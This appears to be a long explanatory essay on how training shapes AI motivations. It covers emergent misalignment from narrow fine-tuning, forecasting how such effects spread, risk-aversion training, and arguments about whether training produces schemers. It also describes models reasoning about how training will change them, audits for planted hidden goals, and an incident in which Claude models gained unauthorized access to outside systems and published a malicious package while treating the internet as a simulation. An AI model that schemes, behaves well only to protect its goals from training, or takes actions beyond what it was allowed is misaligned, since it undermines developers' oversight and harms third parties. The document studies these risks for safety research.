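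Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to prompts that were closer to the training data. They measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from that data in the original model's internal activity. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. Instructing a model to play an evil character produced no such trend, and they reject the explanation that fine-tuning switches a model to such a character. Rewriting training examples in another form, such as turning medical advice into code, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average.

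These results are evidence against a complete change of character, which the 20% rate in the original experiment had already made unlikely. They are compatible with a reckless character that some prompts bring out more than others. For three of the four datasets, the nearer prompts were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer and may explain part of the apparent effect of distance.

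Zhao and colleagues combine the two ideas. They propose that a default persona, the helpful assistant that appears without a system prompt, influences behaviour under every other prompt. To test this, they fine-tuned two small models on every combination of four behaviours, such as mentioning goblins, and 15 system prompts. Each of the 120 resulting models learned one behaviour under one prompt. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the internal activity under each prompt was from the default. The further the training prompt was from the default, the more the behaviour was confined to that prompt, with a correlation of 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other.

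They then deliberately reduced the distance from 0.0221 to 0.0014 by training a model to answer under a playful prompt as it would with no prompt. Next they trained it to be sycophantic under the playful prompt by confirming users' wrong solutions. The rate of sycophancy under that prompt was only 5.6 percentage points higher than the average under other prompts, compared with 26.0 points without the first step. This is better evidence than the correlation, because the hypothesis predicted the direction of the change. The result also means that an auditor needs to know about earlier stages of training, as with the maze agents whose early goals persisted.

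*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark paper from November, says it is still an open question why the effects of narrow fine-tuning spread so broadly.

### A straight line between two subjects

An auditor can sometimes predict how far a behaviour will spread without knowing why it spreads. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Falcon Mamba families to give unsafe advice, or to agree excessively with users, on one subject. They compared how often the models did this on the training subject (in-domain) and on another subject (out-of-domain). The two rates lie close to a straight line on the probit scale.

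The probit of a rate is a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, with that share of the curve to its left. A rate of 50% has a probit of 0, 84% has 1, 97.7% has 2, and 16% has −1. The scale stretches differences near 0% and 100%, where raw rates have little room to move. The line is

probit(out-of-domain rate) = α + β × probit(in-domain rate)

Here α is the intercept and β the slope. Rates of exactly 0% and 100% have no finite probit, so the researchers adjusted every count slightly. For example, 256 unsafe answers out of 256 become 256.5 out of 257, which has a probit of about 2.9.

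Suppose earlier runs gave a slope of 0.6 from medical advice to do-it-yourself advice, close to the slopes measured for this pair, and an intercept of −0.5, which is invented. The prediction for a new model then takes three steps:

1. The model gives unsafe answers to 90% of medical questions. The probit of 90% is 1.28.
2. The line gives −0.5 + 0.6 × 1.28 = 0.27.
3. The share of the bell curve to the left of 0.27 is 61%, so the model should give unsafe answers to about 61% of do-it-yourself questions.

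Mukherjee and colleagues tested such predictions by fitting each line to four of the models and using it on the fifth. The typical error was about 10 percentage points, so a prediction of 61% means roughly 50% to 70%. The median R² was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy. But in 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe advice, the line did worse than guessing the left-out model's average. One OLMo model often differed from the rest. For example, its slope from extreme sports to medicine was 0.16, while the others ranged from 0.39 to 0.66.

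Models from different companies mostly share a line, which suggests that they have similar priors. This may be because they learned from similar text, but the experiment did not test this. Ordinary ways of restraining training, such as penalizing large parameters, mostly moved a model along its line. They reduced the spread by making the model learn less of the behaviour.

Changing which layers to train altered the line itself. From medical to do-it-yourself advice, the slope was 0.63 when the researchers trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. With the invented intercept of −0.5 for both, the predicted rates of unsafe do-it-yourself advice are:

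| Unsafe answers to medical questions | First three layers trained | Last three layers trained |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 17% |
| 50% | 31% | 31% |
| 95% | 70% | 54% |

A shallower slope therefore limits the spread only once the model has learned the behaviour well. The researchers' direct comparisons fit this pattern. They paired runs whose in-domain rates differed by at most two points and compared their out-of-domain rates. Training the last layers lowered the out-of-domain rate by a median of only 2 points across all 1,450 comparisons, but by a median of 28 points where both in-domain rates were at least 50%. The choice of layers made almost no difference to sycophancy, which spread almost completely to other subjects.

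Absolute rates also depend on how the answers are scored. The main judge classified 25.4% of a large set of answers as unsafe, but only 4.3% of the same answers counted as unsafe under the stricter rules from Betley's original experiment. The relation was close to a straight line under both, but an auditor can't use a line fitted to one judge's scores to predict another's.

### Forecasts and fits

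A model's in-domain rate can only be measured after fine-tuning, so the line predicts spread to other subjects but not the result of training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues instead recorded the original model's internal activity on each test prompt. They then fitted a regression from this activity to the alignment scores of the model's answers after fine-tuning. On questions left out of the fit, the regression explained 20% to 50% of the variation in scores. The activity of the pretrained model, before it was trained as an assistant, also predicted the scores.

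This is good evidence that the prior matters, but the regression still needed the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions. The prior also can't explain everything, because different training datasets produced different patterns of scores on the same questions.

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) forecasts failures before anyone fine-tunes the target model. Its benchmark covers 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and sycophancy. A failure counts only if fine-tuning raises its rate by more than harmless fine-tuning would. An AI model reads the dataset and rates how strongly and broadly the data pushes towards bad behaviour. A simple statistical model then combines those ratings with how common the failure usually is and how often the target model already shows it.

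The researchers fitted this forecaster on 12 weaker models and tested it on 5 stronger ones, with datasets it had not seen. Given one case where a failure appeared and one where it didn't, it assigned the higher probability to the case with the failure 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Leading AI models scored between 48% and 65% when the researchers simply asked them for a forecast, and models did slightly worse than chance at forecasting their own behaviour. The failures in this benchmark are answers to multiple-choice questions. When the researchers used the forecasts to remove suspect training examples, results on those questions usually improved, but the benefit in open conversation was unclear.

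The studies differ in what they measured before fine-tuning and in which outcomes they had to see:

| Study | Measured before fine-tuning | Outcomes used in the fit | Tested on outcomes outside the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Dai and colleagues | Distance of each prompt from the training data | Used to choose the best layer | No, for the −0.73 correlation |
| Zhao and colleagues | Distance of each system prompt from the default | The correlation uses all 120 models | No, but experiments that changed the distance supported it |
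| Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues | Internal activity on each test prompt | The same model's scores on other questions | Yes, on new questions |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Nothing about the new model | Other models' rates, plus the new model's in-domain rate | Yes, on new models |
| Chen and colleagues | Ratings of the dataset and the model's original answers | Weaker models trained on other datasets | Yes, on new models and new datasets |

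Chen and colleagues had already run the fine-tuning, so even their forecasts were not predictions of future events. But the forecaster used only information available before the fine-tuning, which makes this the closest of the five to what a developer needs before training. Nadaf's experiment instead tests a cause, because it fixed the directions in advance and then intervened on them, but it gives no forecast for other models.

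### Risk aversion learned with small sums

Developers sometimes want a behaviour to spread as far as possible. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) studies one such behaviour, risk aversion, which could limit the damage from a misaligned AI. A risk-averse AI prefers a likely small gain to an unlikely enormous one, so it would tend to cooperate with people rather than attempt a rebellion that would probably fail. Developers can realistically train this preference only with small stakes, but it would have to hold when the stakes are enormous.

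The team trained Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters, on gambles with prizes of up to $100. They then described choices with astronomically large prizes, in which one option was to cooperate. The learned caution carried over at least partly across 98 orders of magnitude:

| Method | Rate of choosing to cooperate |
|---|---|
| No risk-aversion training | 2% |
| Adding a direction to the model's internal activity, with no change to its parameters | 39% |
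| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Training on example answers | 70% |

The effect also appeared in smaller and larger Qwen models and in two other model families. Even in the best result, the model still chose the risky option about 30% of the time, and the researchers conclude that the method is not yet a reliable failsafe. The team also trained a separate model to score reasoning. It ranked risk-averse reasoning above the alternatives in 99.6% of pairs, but recognizing a cautious answer is easier than producing one.

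Low-stakes training also leaves open which kind of risk aversion a model has learned. For example, one invented rule values a prize of x dollars at √x, and another values it at 1 − e^(−x/50), which levels off near 1 as the prize grows. Each rule picks the option with the higher average value.

| Choice | Rule √x | Rule that levels off |
|---|---|---|
| $40 for certain, or a 60% chance of $100 | Certain prize | Certain prize |
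| $40 for certain, or an 80% chance of $100 | Gamble | Gamble |
| The 80% choice with both prizes 10^68 times larger | Gamble | Certain prize |

The two rules agree on both small choices but disagree on the huge one. Under the first rule, multiplying both prizes by the same number never changes the choice. Under the second, both huge prizes are worth almost exactly 1, so only the probabilities matter. Developers could tell these two rules apart by repeating the first choice with prizes a hundred times smaller, because only the second rule would then switch to the gamble. But choices involving small sums can't exclude a rule that matches one of these up to a million dollars and differs above that, so the outcome in such cases depends on the prior.

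That prior seems to differ between models. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured the risk premium, the share of a gamble's average value that a model will give up for certainty. For Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, it rose from about 5% for gambles worth $10 to about 15% for gambles worth $10 million. Qwen3-8B stayed close to risk-neutral throughout. The paper suggests that the leading models may be reproducing a human pattern from their training data, since people also tend to become more cautious as stakes rise. Results from Qwen3-8B may not carry over to those models, and a test at one level of stakes doesn't establish how a model will behave at another. The astronomical prizes also existed only in a prompt, so the 70% rate measures how the model answers questions about such choices. Nobody has tested it with real resources at stake.

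## Judge arguments from simplicity and counting about goals that training cannot reveal

Moving a coin reveals a game-playing agent's goal because the agent doesn't know that anyone is testing it. A more capable model might know. Suppose it has a long-term goal that its developers never intended, and it works out that they will retrain it if the goal shows. It then has a reason to earn as much reward as it can and wait. Joe Carlsmith, in *Scheming AIs* (2023), calls such a model a schemer. He compares it with three other kinds of model that can also do well in training:

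- A training saint pursues the goal that its developers specified.
- A misgeneralized model pursues some other goal that happened to earn full reward, without aiming at reward.
- A reward-seeker pursues reward on the current episode and nothing beyond it.

A schemer and a training saint behave alike on every test that the schemer recognizes as a test, so good behaviour has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The ratio isn't exactly 1, because a schemer may mistake a staged opportunity for a real one. But when a record of good behaviour is the only evidence, the probability of scheming depends almost entirely on the prior.

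### Two arguments for expecting schemers

A counting argument, as *counting arguments in ai safety* (2026) describes the pattern, starts from a space that contains many more Xs than Ys. It concludes that a draw from the space will probably be an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, quote the strict version from the scheming report before attacking it:

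1. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward.
2. A schemer can earn high reward with almost any goal that reaches beyond the current episode, because good behaviour in training serves all such goals.
3. So more of the possible models that earn high reward are schemers than non-schemers.
4. Other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

The last step works only if the possible models are about equally likely, or at least if the likely ones are not mostly non-schemers. Carlsmith finds a weaker, "hazy" version more convincing. In this version, the possibility of scheming deserves substantial weight because there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, and nobody has explained why training would avoid them all.

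The simplicity argument adds a claim about what training favours:

1. Among models that earn equal reward, training favours those that run simpler algorithms.
2. A schemer can have whichever long-term goal is simplest, whereas a training saint must have the specified goal.
3. So the simplest schemer is probably simpler than the simplest training saint.
4. Other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

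An argument from simplicity needs a definition of "simpler" that doesn't just mean "more probable". Carlsmith imagines a town of a thousand people, one of whom is a murderer. "The murderer is a man" is simpler than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog" only in that it starts out more probable. He calls this trivial simplicity, because anyone who defines simple hypotheses as probable ones learns nothing from hearing that they are probable. Occam's razor is the substantive claim that hypotheses that are simpler by some independent measure are more likely. The two kinds of simplicity are easy to confuse when reasoning about schemers. If most of the possible models are schemers, "training produced a schemer" is a trivially simple hypothesis, but it doesn't follow that any particular schemer runs a simple algorithm.

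He considers two substantive measures of simplicity. One is the length of the program you would get by rewriting the network's algorithm in an ordinary programming language, though that length depends on the language chosen. The other, which he prefers, is the number of parameters the network uses for the algorithm. A network that uses fewer parameters for one job has more left for others, so training for reward could favour simplicity in this sense without any further bias towards it.

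### Are fifty parameters a lot?

Carlsmith tries to estimate an upper limit on the schemer's simplicity advantage. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent concepts as complex as honesty, and knows at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes at most about a million parameters, or a millionth of the model. Even this overstates the saving, because a schemer also needs the concept to understand and imitate what its developers want.

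The remaining difference in simplicity is in the parameters needed to turn one known concept into a goal instead of another. In a simplified picture, the model keeps its concepts in a numbered list, and its goal is a pointer to an entry. A 50-bit pointer can reach any entry in a list of 2^50. At one parameter per bit, a schemer with the simplest possible pointer would save at most about 50 parameters out of a trillion. Carlsmith offers this as an aid to intuition and doubts that real networks contain anything like this list.

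Whether 50 parameters matter depends on how training selects for simplicity. If a simpler goal helps only by freeing parameters for other uses, the advantage is negligible. If every extra bit halves a model's prior, as in Solomonoff induction, a 50-bit difference gives odds of 2^50 to 1 (about 10^15 to 1). Experiments have measured a preference for simple functions in small networks, but those functions had only a few inputs and involved no long-term goals, so the results don't settle how strongly training favors simpler goals.

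A steep simplicity prior would also make odd predictions. If the simplest long-term goal were "maximize hydrogen", a model trained only to collect gold coins should end up wanting hydrogen. Carlsmith is sceptical of such predictions. If goals that came up often in training are simpler to point to, the specified goal and reward itself would benefit too, since they came up most often. Carlsmith also notes that the usual explanation for a simplicity bias doesn't carry over to goals. Simple theories may predict well because the world contains simple patterns, but there is no true goal for a model's goal to match.

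### The same count predicts that networks never generalize

Belrose and Pope reply with a parody. A network has to compute a fairly specific function to do well on new data, while an overfitted network can do almost anything on that data. So there are more overfitted networks than networks that generalize, and training should produce one that overfits.

They consider a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. With 19,999 possible sums for each of 100 million pairs of numbers, about 10^430,096,561 functions fit all the examples. The share of these that get even half of the other problems right is so small that high-precision software rounds it to zero. The network still learned to add numbers it hadn't seen. The random-label experiment had already shown that networks can represent functions that generalize badly, and Belrose and Pope describe an experiment by Tom Goldstein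 and colleagues that found such functions close to a network that generalized well. Ordinary training produced a network with 98.5% accuracy on new data, but networks close to it in parameter space fitted the training data almost perfectly and scored below 53% on new data, where guessing would score 50%.

They trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule of giving every possible outcome equal probability when there is no reason to favour any. The results depend on how one divides the outcomes. Someone who lists "the model schemes" and "the model doesn't scheme" gets a 50% chance of scheming, while someone who lists every possible goal separately gets nearly 100%. The rule works for dice only because people make them to land on each side equally often.

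The parody defeats any argument that gives equal weight to every function that fits the training data, but it doesn't show that training avoids schemers. Decades of networks that generalize have ruled out overfitted networks, which fail on new examples from the same source. A schemer passes on those examples, so the same record doesn't rule out schemers.

Belrose and Pope offer some evidence about what the actual prior favours. Networks tend to prefer functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, while a schemer must change its behaviour sharply when subtle cues suggest that it could get away with misbehaving. This is the right kind of evidence, but it isn't strong. The preference varies with a network's design, and the Terminator model's behaviour did change sharply in response to a small cue, becoming murderous when the year was given as 1984.

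Belrose and Pope also object to the picture of a "goal slot", a separate part of the system that holds a goal for the rest to serve. They see a goal as a way of describing patterns in behaviour, so on their view there is no list of possible slot contents to count. Their example is a hospital planner in which a language model proposes surgical plans and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. They argue that with enough proposals, the system would pick something useless, such as cleaning the operating room forever, but wouldn't start blackmailing the management. That is plausible for a classifier that learned from old hospital records, but it is weak evidence about a system that can model its own training and plan around it. The problem also remains without a goal slot, because Belrose and Pope leave open which of the behavioural patterns in the training data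 will dominate in unfamiliar situations.

### Counting the unused bits

In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger defended a corrected counting argument. It counts the programs or parameter settings that produce a function, rather than the functions themselves. A simple function needs few bits to specify, and the remaining bits can take any values, so many settings produce it.

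A toy computer with six-bit programs is enough to show the effect. Each program gives an output of 0 or 1 for each of five inputs:

- A program that begins with 00 outputs 1 every time and ignores its other four bits.
- A program that begins with 01 outputs 0 every time and also ignores its other four bits.
- A program that begins with 1 uses its other five bits as a table of the five outputs.

In training, the first three outputs are all 1. Four functions fit:

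| Outputs for the five inputs | Programs that produce them | Share of the fitting programs |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 16 that begin with 00, plus 111111 | 85% |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 111110 | 5% |
| 1, 1, 1, 0, 1 | 111101 | 5% |
| 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 111100 | 5% |

Three of the four functions that fit the data break the pattern, but 17 of the 20 programs that fit the data continue it. A simplicity prior gives the same answer because "always 1" takes two bits to specify and so has a weight of 2^−2, or 16/64, while each table takes six bits and has a weight of 1/64. Counting programs and penalizing length are therefore the same calculation, and neither predicts overfitting.

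One commenter on the essay applied this to goals. "The goal is", followed by whatever happens to come next, is a shorter specification than "the goal is helpfulness", and more goals satisfy it. In six bits, let a program that begins with 0 be a long-term planner whose goal is whatever the other five bits spell, and assume that all 32 such goals lead to scheming. Let a program that begins with 1 pursue directly whatever its other bits spell, and assume that only "follow instructions" then earns full reward. Small changes to this code change the result:

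| Code | Schemers | Instruction-followers | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Follow instructions" takes all six bits | 32 | 1 | 32 to 1 for scheming |
| "Follow instructions" takes two bits | 32 | 16 | 2 to 1 for scheming |
| The same, and scheming takes three more fixed bits | 4 | 16 | 4 to 1 for following instructions |

Counting and simplicity agree within every row, so they are equivalent, but their equivalence doesn't show which row describes a neural network. Another commenter asked what counting still contributes once the possibilities have unequal weights. It adds up the weights, and the weights determine the conclusion.

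The disagreement about scheming mostly concerns the last two rows. Pretraining on human text might make "follow instructions" simple to specify. Carlsmith suggests that a schemer may need extra parameters for reasoning about when to defect. The commenter who compared the two specifications replies that the worry concerns powerful AI, which can already plan and deceive, so every candidate already has the machinery this reasoning needs. This seems right about the ability to plan, but less obviously right about a standing habit of applying that ability to the model's own training.

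CoinRun is also limited evidence about models that are able to scheme. Moving the coin in 2% of training levels largely corrected the agent's goal, and a critic of the counting argument cited this as a sign that networks don't pick up bizarre goals that happen to fit their training. But the CoinRun agent can't scheme, so it earns less reward if it pursues most wrong goals. A model that can scheme could have nearly any long-term goal and still do well on every training task.

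### Fitness multiplied by a prior

The December 2025 essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* combines reward and a prior in one calculation. The calculation applies to cognitive patterns, which are computations inside an AI that influence what the AI does. For example, a robot may contain a circuit that makes it reach for trash whenever trash is in view. If reaching for trash earns reward, training strengthens the circuit. A pattern's fitness is how much the actions it causes lead to its own influence after training. A forecaster predicts what a pattern would do, works out how much those actions would help it survive selection, and then weights the result by an implicit prior, which covers every consideration except selection on behaviour.

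The essay finds that three kinds of motivation reach the highest fitness in a simple setting where reward alone determines which motivations survive. Reward-seekers and their close relatives want reward or influence itself. Schemers want something that influence will later help them get. The third kind is a patchwork of narrow motives, such as passing tests and pleasing the grader, that together happen to earn full reward. The motivation developers intended usually has lower fitness, because real reward signals sometimes reinforce disobeying the developers.

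Suppose, with invented numbers, that following instructions has half the fitness of the other two candidates in this table. Multiplying each prior by fitness, and rescaling so that each column adds up to 100%, gives a different winner for each prior:

| Motivation | Fitness | Prior that stresses human text | Prior that stresses speed | Prior that stresses counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow instructions | 0.5 | 80% → **67%** | 20% → 11% | 20% → 11% |
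| Seek reward | 1 | 15% → 25% | 60% → **67%** | 20% → 22% |
| Scheme | 1 | 5% → 8% | 20% → 22% | 60% → **67%** |

More training changes the odds between two goals only if their fitness differs. If each round of training multiplies the weights by fitness again, four rounds starting from the human-text prior leave following instructions at 20%, reward-seeking at 60% and scheming at 20%. Reward-seeking stays three times as likely as scheming after any number of rounds because their fitness is equal, just as a million ordinary episodes left the odds between coin and wall unchanged.

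Developers also select models by testing them and discarding those they dislike. For example, they can offer a model high reward for doing something harmful. According to the essay, a reward-seeker would likely accept, while a schemer would likely refuse to protect its chances of deployment. If such tests cut the reward-seeker's fitness to 0.1, the speed prior in the table yields a schemer 56% of the time instead of 22%. Screening out one unintended motivation can therefore make another, harder to detect, more likely.

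The model simplifies training by ignoring the order of events, but an AI caught early in one kind of cheating may never try a subtler version that would have been rewarded. The essay's author has since stressed that the model also leaves out reflection, which might be the main source of an AI's motives, and that motives may keep changing during deployment as copies of an AI share memories and influence one another. Neither fitness in training nor a prior over initial motives would capture these later changes.

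### Is slowness a matter of prior or of reward?

A schemer has to work out why good behaviour serves its goal, and a reward-seeker can skip that step. *The behavioral selection model* lists this speed advantage among the implicit priors but labels it speed "priors/penalties", although a prior and a penalty work differently. If developers subtract reward for long chains of reasoning, the penalty lowers a slow schemer's fitness. If the reward ignores length but the network can do only so much computation before each word, training may have trouble finding slow algorithms in the first place, which is an effect of the prior. Carlsmith makes the same distinction for simplicity, which can contribute to reward or act as an additional criterion alongside it.

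A prior that halves the odds of scheming still halves them at the end of training, but a penalty that removes 1% of schemers' remaining weight in every round leaves them with 37% of their original weight after 100 rounds and less than 1% after 500.

Either effect may be small in practice. A schemer could decide once to behave well by default, then rely on quick habits and think again only when something unusual came up. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay accepts that the effort of keeping a false story straight is evidence against deception, but adds that it might be infinitesimal. Developers could investigate this by training copies of a model with different length penalties, though they would have to check whether scheming became rarer or only less visible in the written reasoning.

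### Models that consider how training will change them

Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, report that a language model thought about its own training without prompting. People had argued for years about whether this would ever happen. The two researchers, at the safety organization Apollo Research, were reading transcripts of ordinary behavioural tests of GLM-5.3. Occasionally the model reasoned that developers might train on its output, and that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later. It sometimes took this into account when deciding what to do. Nothing in the tests mentioned training or future models, and the researchers hadn't tried to provoke such reasoning, which they call update-aware.

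OpenAI describes similar reasoning in an internal model during reinforcement learning. In some cases the model avoided behaviour that training might reinforce, and in others it considered the risk and went ahead. It also added warnings with training in mind, and asked for its output to be excluded from training or given a negative reward. Sometimes it used its own behaviour as a clue to what earlier training had rewarded.

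Scheming took three extra bits in the toy code. These cases show that at least two models already do some of the reasoning those bits stood for, so a forecaster can no longer assume that training would have to build it from nothing. The models also meet a precondition for faking good behaviour, since a model can't protect a goal from training without considering what training does.

They don't show that either model has a goal its developers would reject. Højmark and Newman think that GLM-5.3 was trying to protect goals it took to be the intended ones, and warn that the same reasoning could preserve bad ones. A well-meaning model whose goal is to stay honest and a schemer whose goal is to stay as it is could both write such a passage, so its likelihood ratio between them may be close to 1. The word "occasionally" doesn't give a prior probability either.

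It is also unclear whether the reasoning came from a prior at all. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that it developed during reinforcement learning, from reward-seeking and elaborate attempts to work out the rules of the test, in which case selection produced it. If it were already common in the pretrained model, which was trained on a great deal of text about AI training, it would belong to the prior. Comparing versions of the model saved at different points in training could separate these explanations. The researchers also call for studying the reasoning throughout training, because it is most worrying while training is still going on.

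A model that thinks about its training benefits from scheming only if good behaviour really does preserve its goal. Carlsmith points out that this fits badly with a very strong simplicity bias, because training would then keep simplifying the goal however well the model behaved. A schemer that understood this would have less reason to scheme. The simplicity argument therefore works only if the bias is strong enough to select a schemer but not so strong that it destroys the schemer's goal.

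### Which steps have measurements behind them

An auditor can grade the steps separately, because the evidence for them is so uneven:

| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Training doesn't weight all fitting functions equally | Measurement, in many kinds of network |
| Training favours simple functions | Measurement, mostly in small networks, and dependent on their design |
| That preference extends to long-term goals | Intuition |
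| Almost any long-term goal would motivate good behaviour in training | Reasoning about incentives, given a model that understands its situation |
| A schemer's simpler goal saves at most about 50 parameters | Arithmetic on assumed numbers |
| Scheming is slow enough for training to remove it | Intuition, though developers could test it |
| Models reason about how training will change them | Observation, in at least two models |
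| Models do so to protect goals that nobody intended | Neither GLM-5.3 nor OpenAI's model has shown it |

Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously in future systems at perhaps 0.1% or less. That figure rests on intuition as much as the arguments they criticize do, because showing that an argument for scheming fails does not show how rare scheming is. Someone who starts at 0.1% needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 999 to 1 to reach even odds, while someone who starts at 10% needs only 9 to 1. Evidence with a ratio of 100 to 1, which would be remarkable for any present test, would raise the first person's estimate to about 9% and the second's to about 92%.

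## Audit the finished model, and check what it assumes about its situation

Arguments have not resolved the wide disagreement about how often training produces schemers, but an auditor can look for evidence in a finished model's training data, behaviour or internals. An assumption that never affected the training loss is hard to detect from any of the three, because nothing in training would have corrected it.

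Training data can show that an assumption went untested. A search of the original CoinRun levels would have shown that the coin was always in the same place, but not what the agent would do if the coin were moved. A behavioural test can show how the agent would respond, if the auditor thinks of the right situation, can build it, and can make it convincing enough that the model acts as it would in real use.

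Inspecting a network's internals could in principle reveal an assumption without any staging. But some assumptions exist because the network fails to make a distinction. The robot that treats every cold vial as usable has no internal state for "cold but spoiled", so even an auditor who reads its network perfectly will miss the assumption unless they already know that state should be there. If the network represents the assumption, the auditor still has to change that representation and see whether the behaviour changes, since networks can encode information that doesn't affect what they do.

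### Searching for a goal that researchers planted

Researchers usually test an auditing method by planting something for it to find. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a language model the hidden goal of doing whatever it believed reward models rate highly. A reward model is a network that scores answers during training in place of a human rater. The researchers first trained the language model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, such as a supposed tendency to rate recipes higher if they include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of those flaws, and confirmed that it also exploited others it had not been trained to exploit.

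Four teams who knew none of this looked for worrying behaviour in the model and for its cause. Three had access to the model's parameters and training data, and all three found the hidden goal. The fourth could only send prompts and read the answers, and it failed. The successful teams combined behavioural tests, tools for reading the network's internal activity, and searches of the training data, which could turn up the documents about reward models. This was one model and four teams, only one of which lacked the extra access, so the result doesn't give a general success rate or show how much of the difference came from access.

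*AuditBench* (2026) tests auditing on a larger scale, with 56 models that each have one of 14 planted behaviours. The auditor is an AI agent that questions the model over many turns and then names the behaviour it thinks researchers planted. The benchmark gives the agent different tools to measure how much each one helps. The agent did best with black-box tools, which help it write prompts and study the answers without looking inside the network.

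That seems to conflict with the earlier result, in which the team restricted to prompts failed, but that team also lacked the training data, which may have mattered more than access to the parameters. And when one AI agent tests several tools, the results depend on how well it can use each of them. A tool that shows thousands of internal features may contain the answer and still not help an agent that can't tell which features matter.

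Finding a planted goal is also easier than finding an assumption that nobody intended. Researchers plant a goal by training the model on examples of it, so it leaves traces in the data and affects the training loss. They check that the behaviour occurs, so that auditors have something to find, and they can compare the auditors' answers with the goal they planted. An untested assumption may have no examples in the data and may never show in ordinary use, and researchers have no known answer to check the auditors' findings against.

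Passing an audit can be much weaker evidence that a model has no unintended assumption than that it has no planted goal. Suppose an audit finds planted goals 75% of the time and never raises a false alarm. A model with a planted goal passes 25% of the time and a model without one always passes, so passing has a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1 in favour of there being no planted goal. If the same audit would detect an unintended assumption only 10% of the time, the ratio is about 1.1 to 1, which is almost no evidence. Researchers can estimate the 75% from experiments with planted goals, but nobody has a comparable way to measure the 10%.

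### Will world models be readable?

Audits would be easier if networks' world models used concepts that people recognize. The alignment researcher John Wentworth has argued that they may, and he calls this idea the natural abstraction hypothesis. Most details of a physical system have no noticeable effect on anything far away, and a short summary captures the few that do. A litre of air contains more than 10^22 molecules, but someone across the room can predict almost everything they will notice about it from its temperature, pressure and volume. If the world makes some summaries much more useful than others, people and networks that learn to predict the same world should arrive at similar ones.

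The orbit experiments support a weak version of this, since some of the networks learned to represent forces or ellipses, both of which physicists use. But which one they learned depended on the training set-up, and the original network predicted orbits well without a usable law of force. So even if useful summaries exist, a given network may not have learned the one an auditor expects. The hypothesis also does little to predict which goal an agent will pursue. An agent that has the natural concepts "coin" and "wall" may still run to the wall rather than the coin.

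Even if a network has a concept, people may not be able to read it. Many researchers expected individual neurons to be unreadable, because a network can spread one concept over many neurons and use one neuron for several unrelated concepts. They turned to sparse autoencoders, additional networks that translate the original network's internal activity into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once.

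Individual neurons may be more useful than this. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed that neurons in one main type of layer describe a language model's activity as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. They used these neurons to trace circuits, the chains of internal steps that produce a particular output.

If this result holds for the largest models, auditors will need fewer intermediate tools, each of which can introduce errors. But an auditor who knows exactly what a neuron detects still doesn't know how the network will use it. A coin-seeker and a wall-runner could both have a neuron that detects walls, since the coin-seeker needs to avoid collisions. To tell the two agents apart, an auditor has to trace how the neuron influences action in a situation where their goals call for different actions. Auditors would therefore still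 need the list of rivals even if every neuron were perfectly readable.

### Treating the real internet as a simulation

One untested assumption has already led models to break into other people's systems. In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents during cybersecurity tests of those models. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to retrieve secret information from a target computer. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected. In seven runs across the four incidents, they gained unauthorized access to systems unrelated to the exercise.

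In the most worrying run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, all probably belonging to security companies that scan new packages. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. When Anthropic first disclosed the incident in July, it concluded that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. By September, the company thought it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on the model's own statements about them.

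To check whether the model could recognize the evidence, the investigators showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each output from the incident in isolation. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model's reasoning had clearly treated the evidence as a sign of reality after only about 1% of its actions. After 72% of them, it described the evidence as part of the simulation, and after the rest it didn't address whether the system was real.

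Some of that difference is reasonable. The instructions had told the model that there was no internet, which the separate copies didn't know, so a Bayesian would start with high odds on a simulation. But enough evidence should change those odds. If they start at 1,000 to 1 for a simulation, ten independent signs that are each twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation bring them to about even. Mythos 5 instead tended to read signs of reality as signs of an unusually elaborate simulation.

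An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, spent a long time testing its surroundings and decided that it was in a sealed replica of the entire internet. A perfect replica gives the same outputs as the original, so no output can count against it. The only reason to reject it is a low prior, and this prior should be very low, because somebody would have had to copy the internet for an exercise. The evidence also fit the replica less well than the real internet. Separate copies of the model judged 66% of what it had seen to be signs of reality, compared with 31% in its reasoning at the time.

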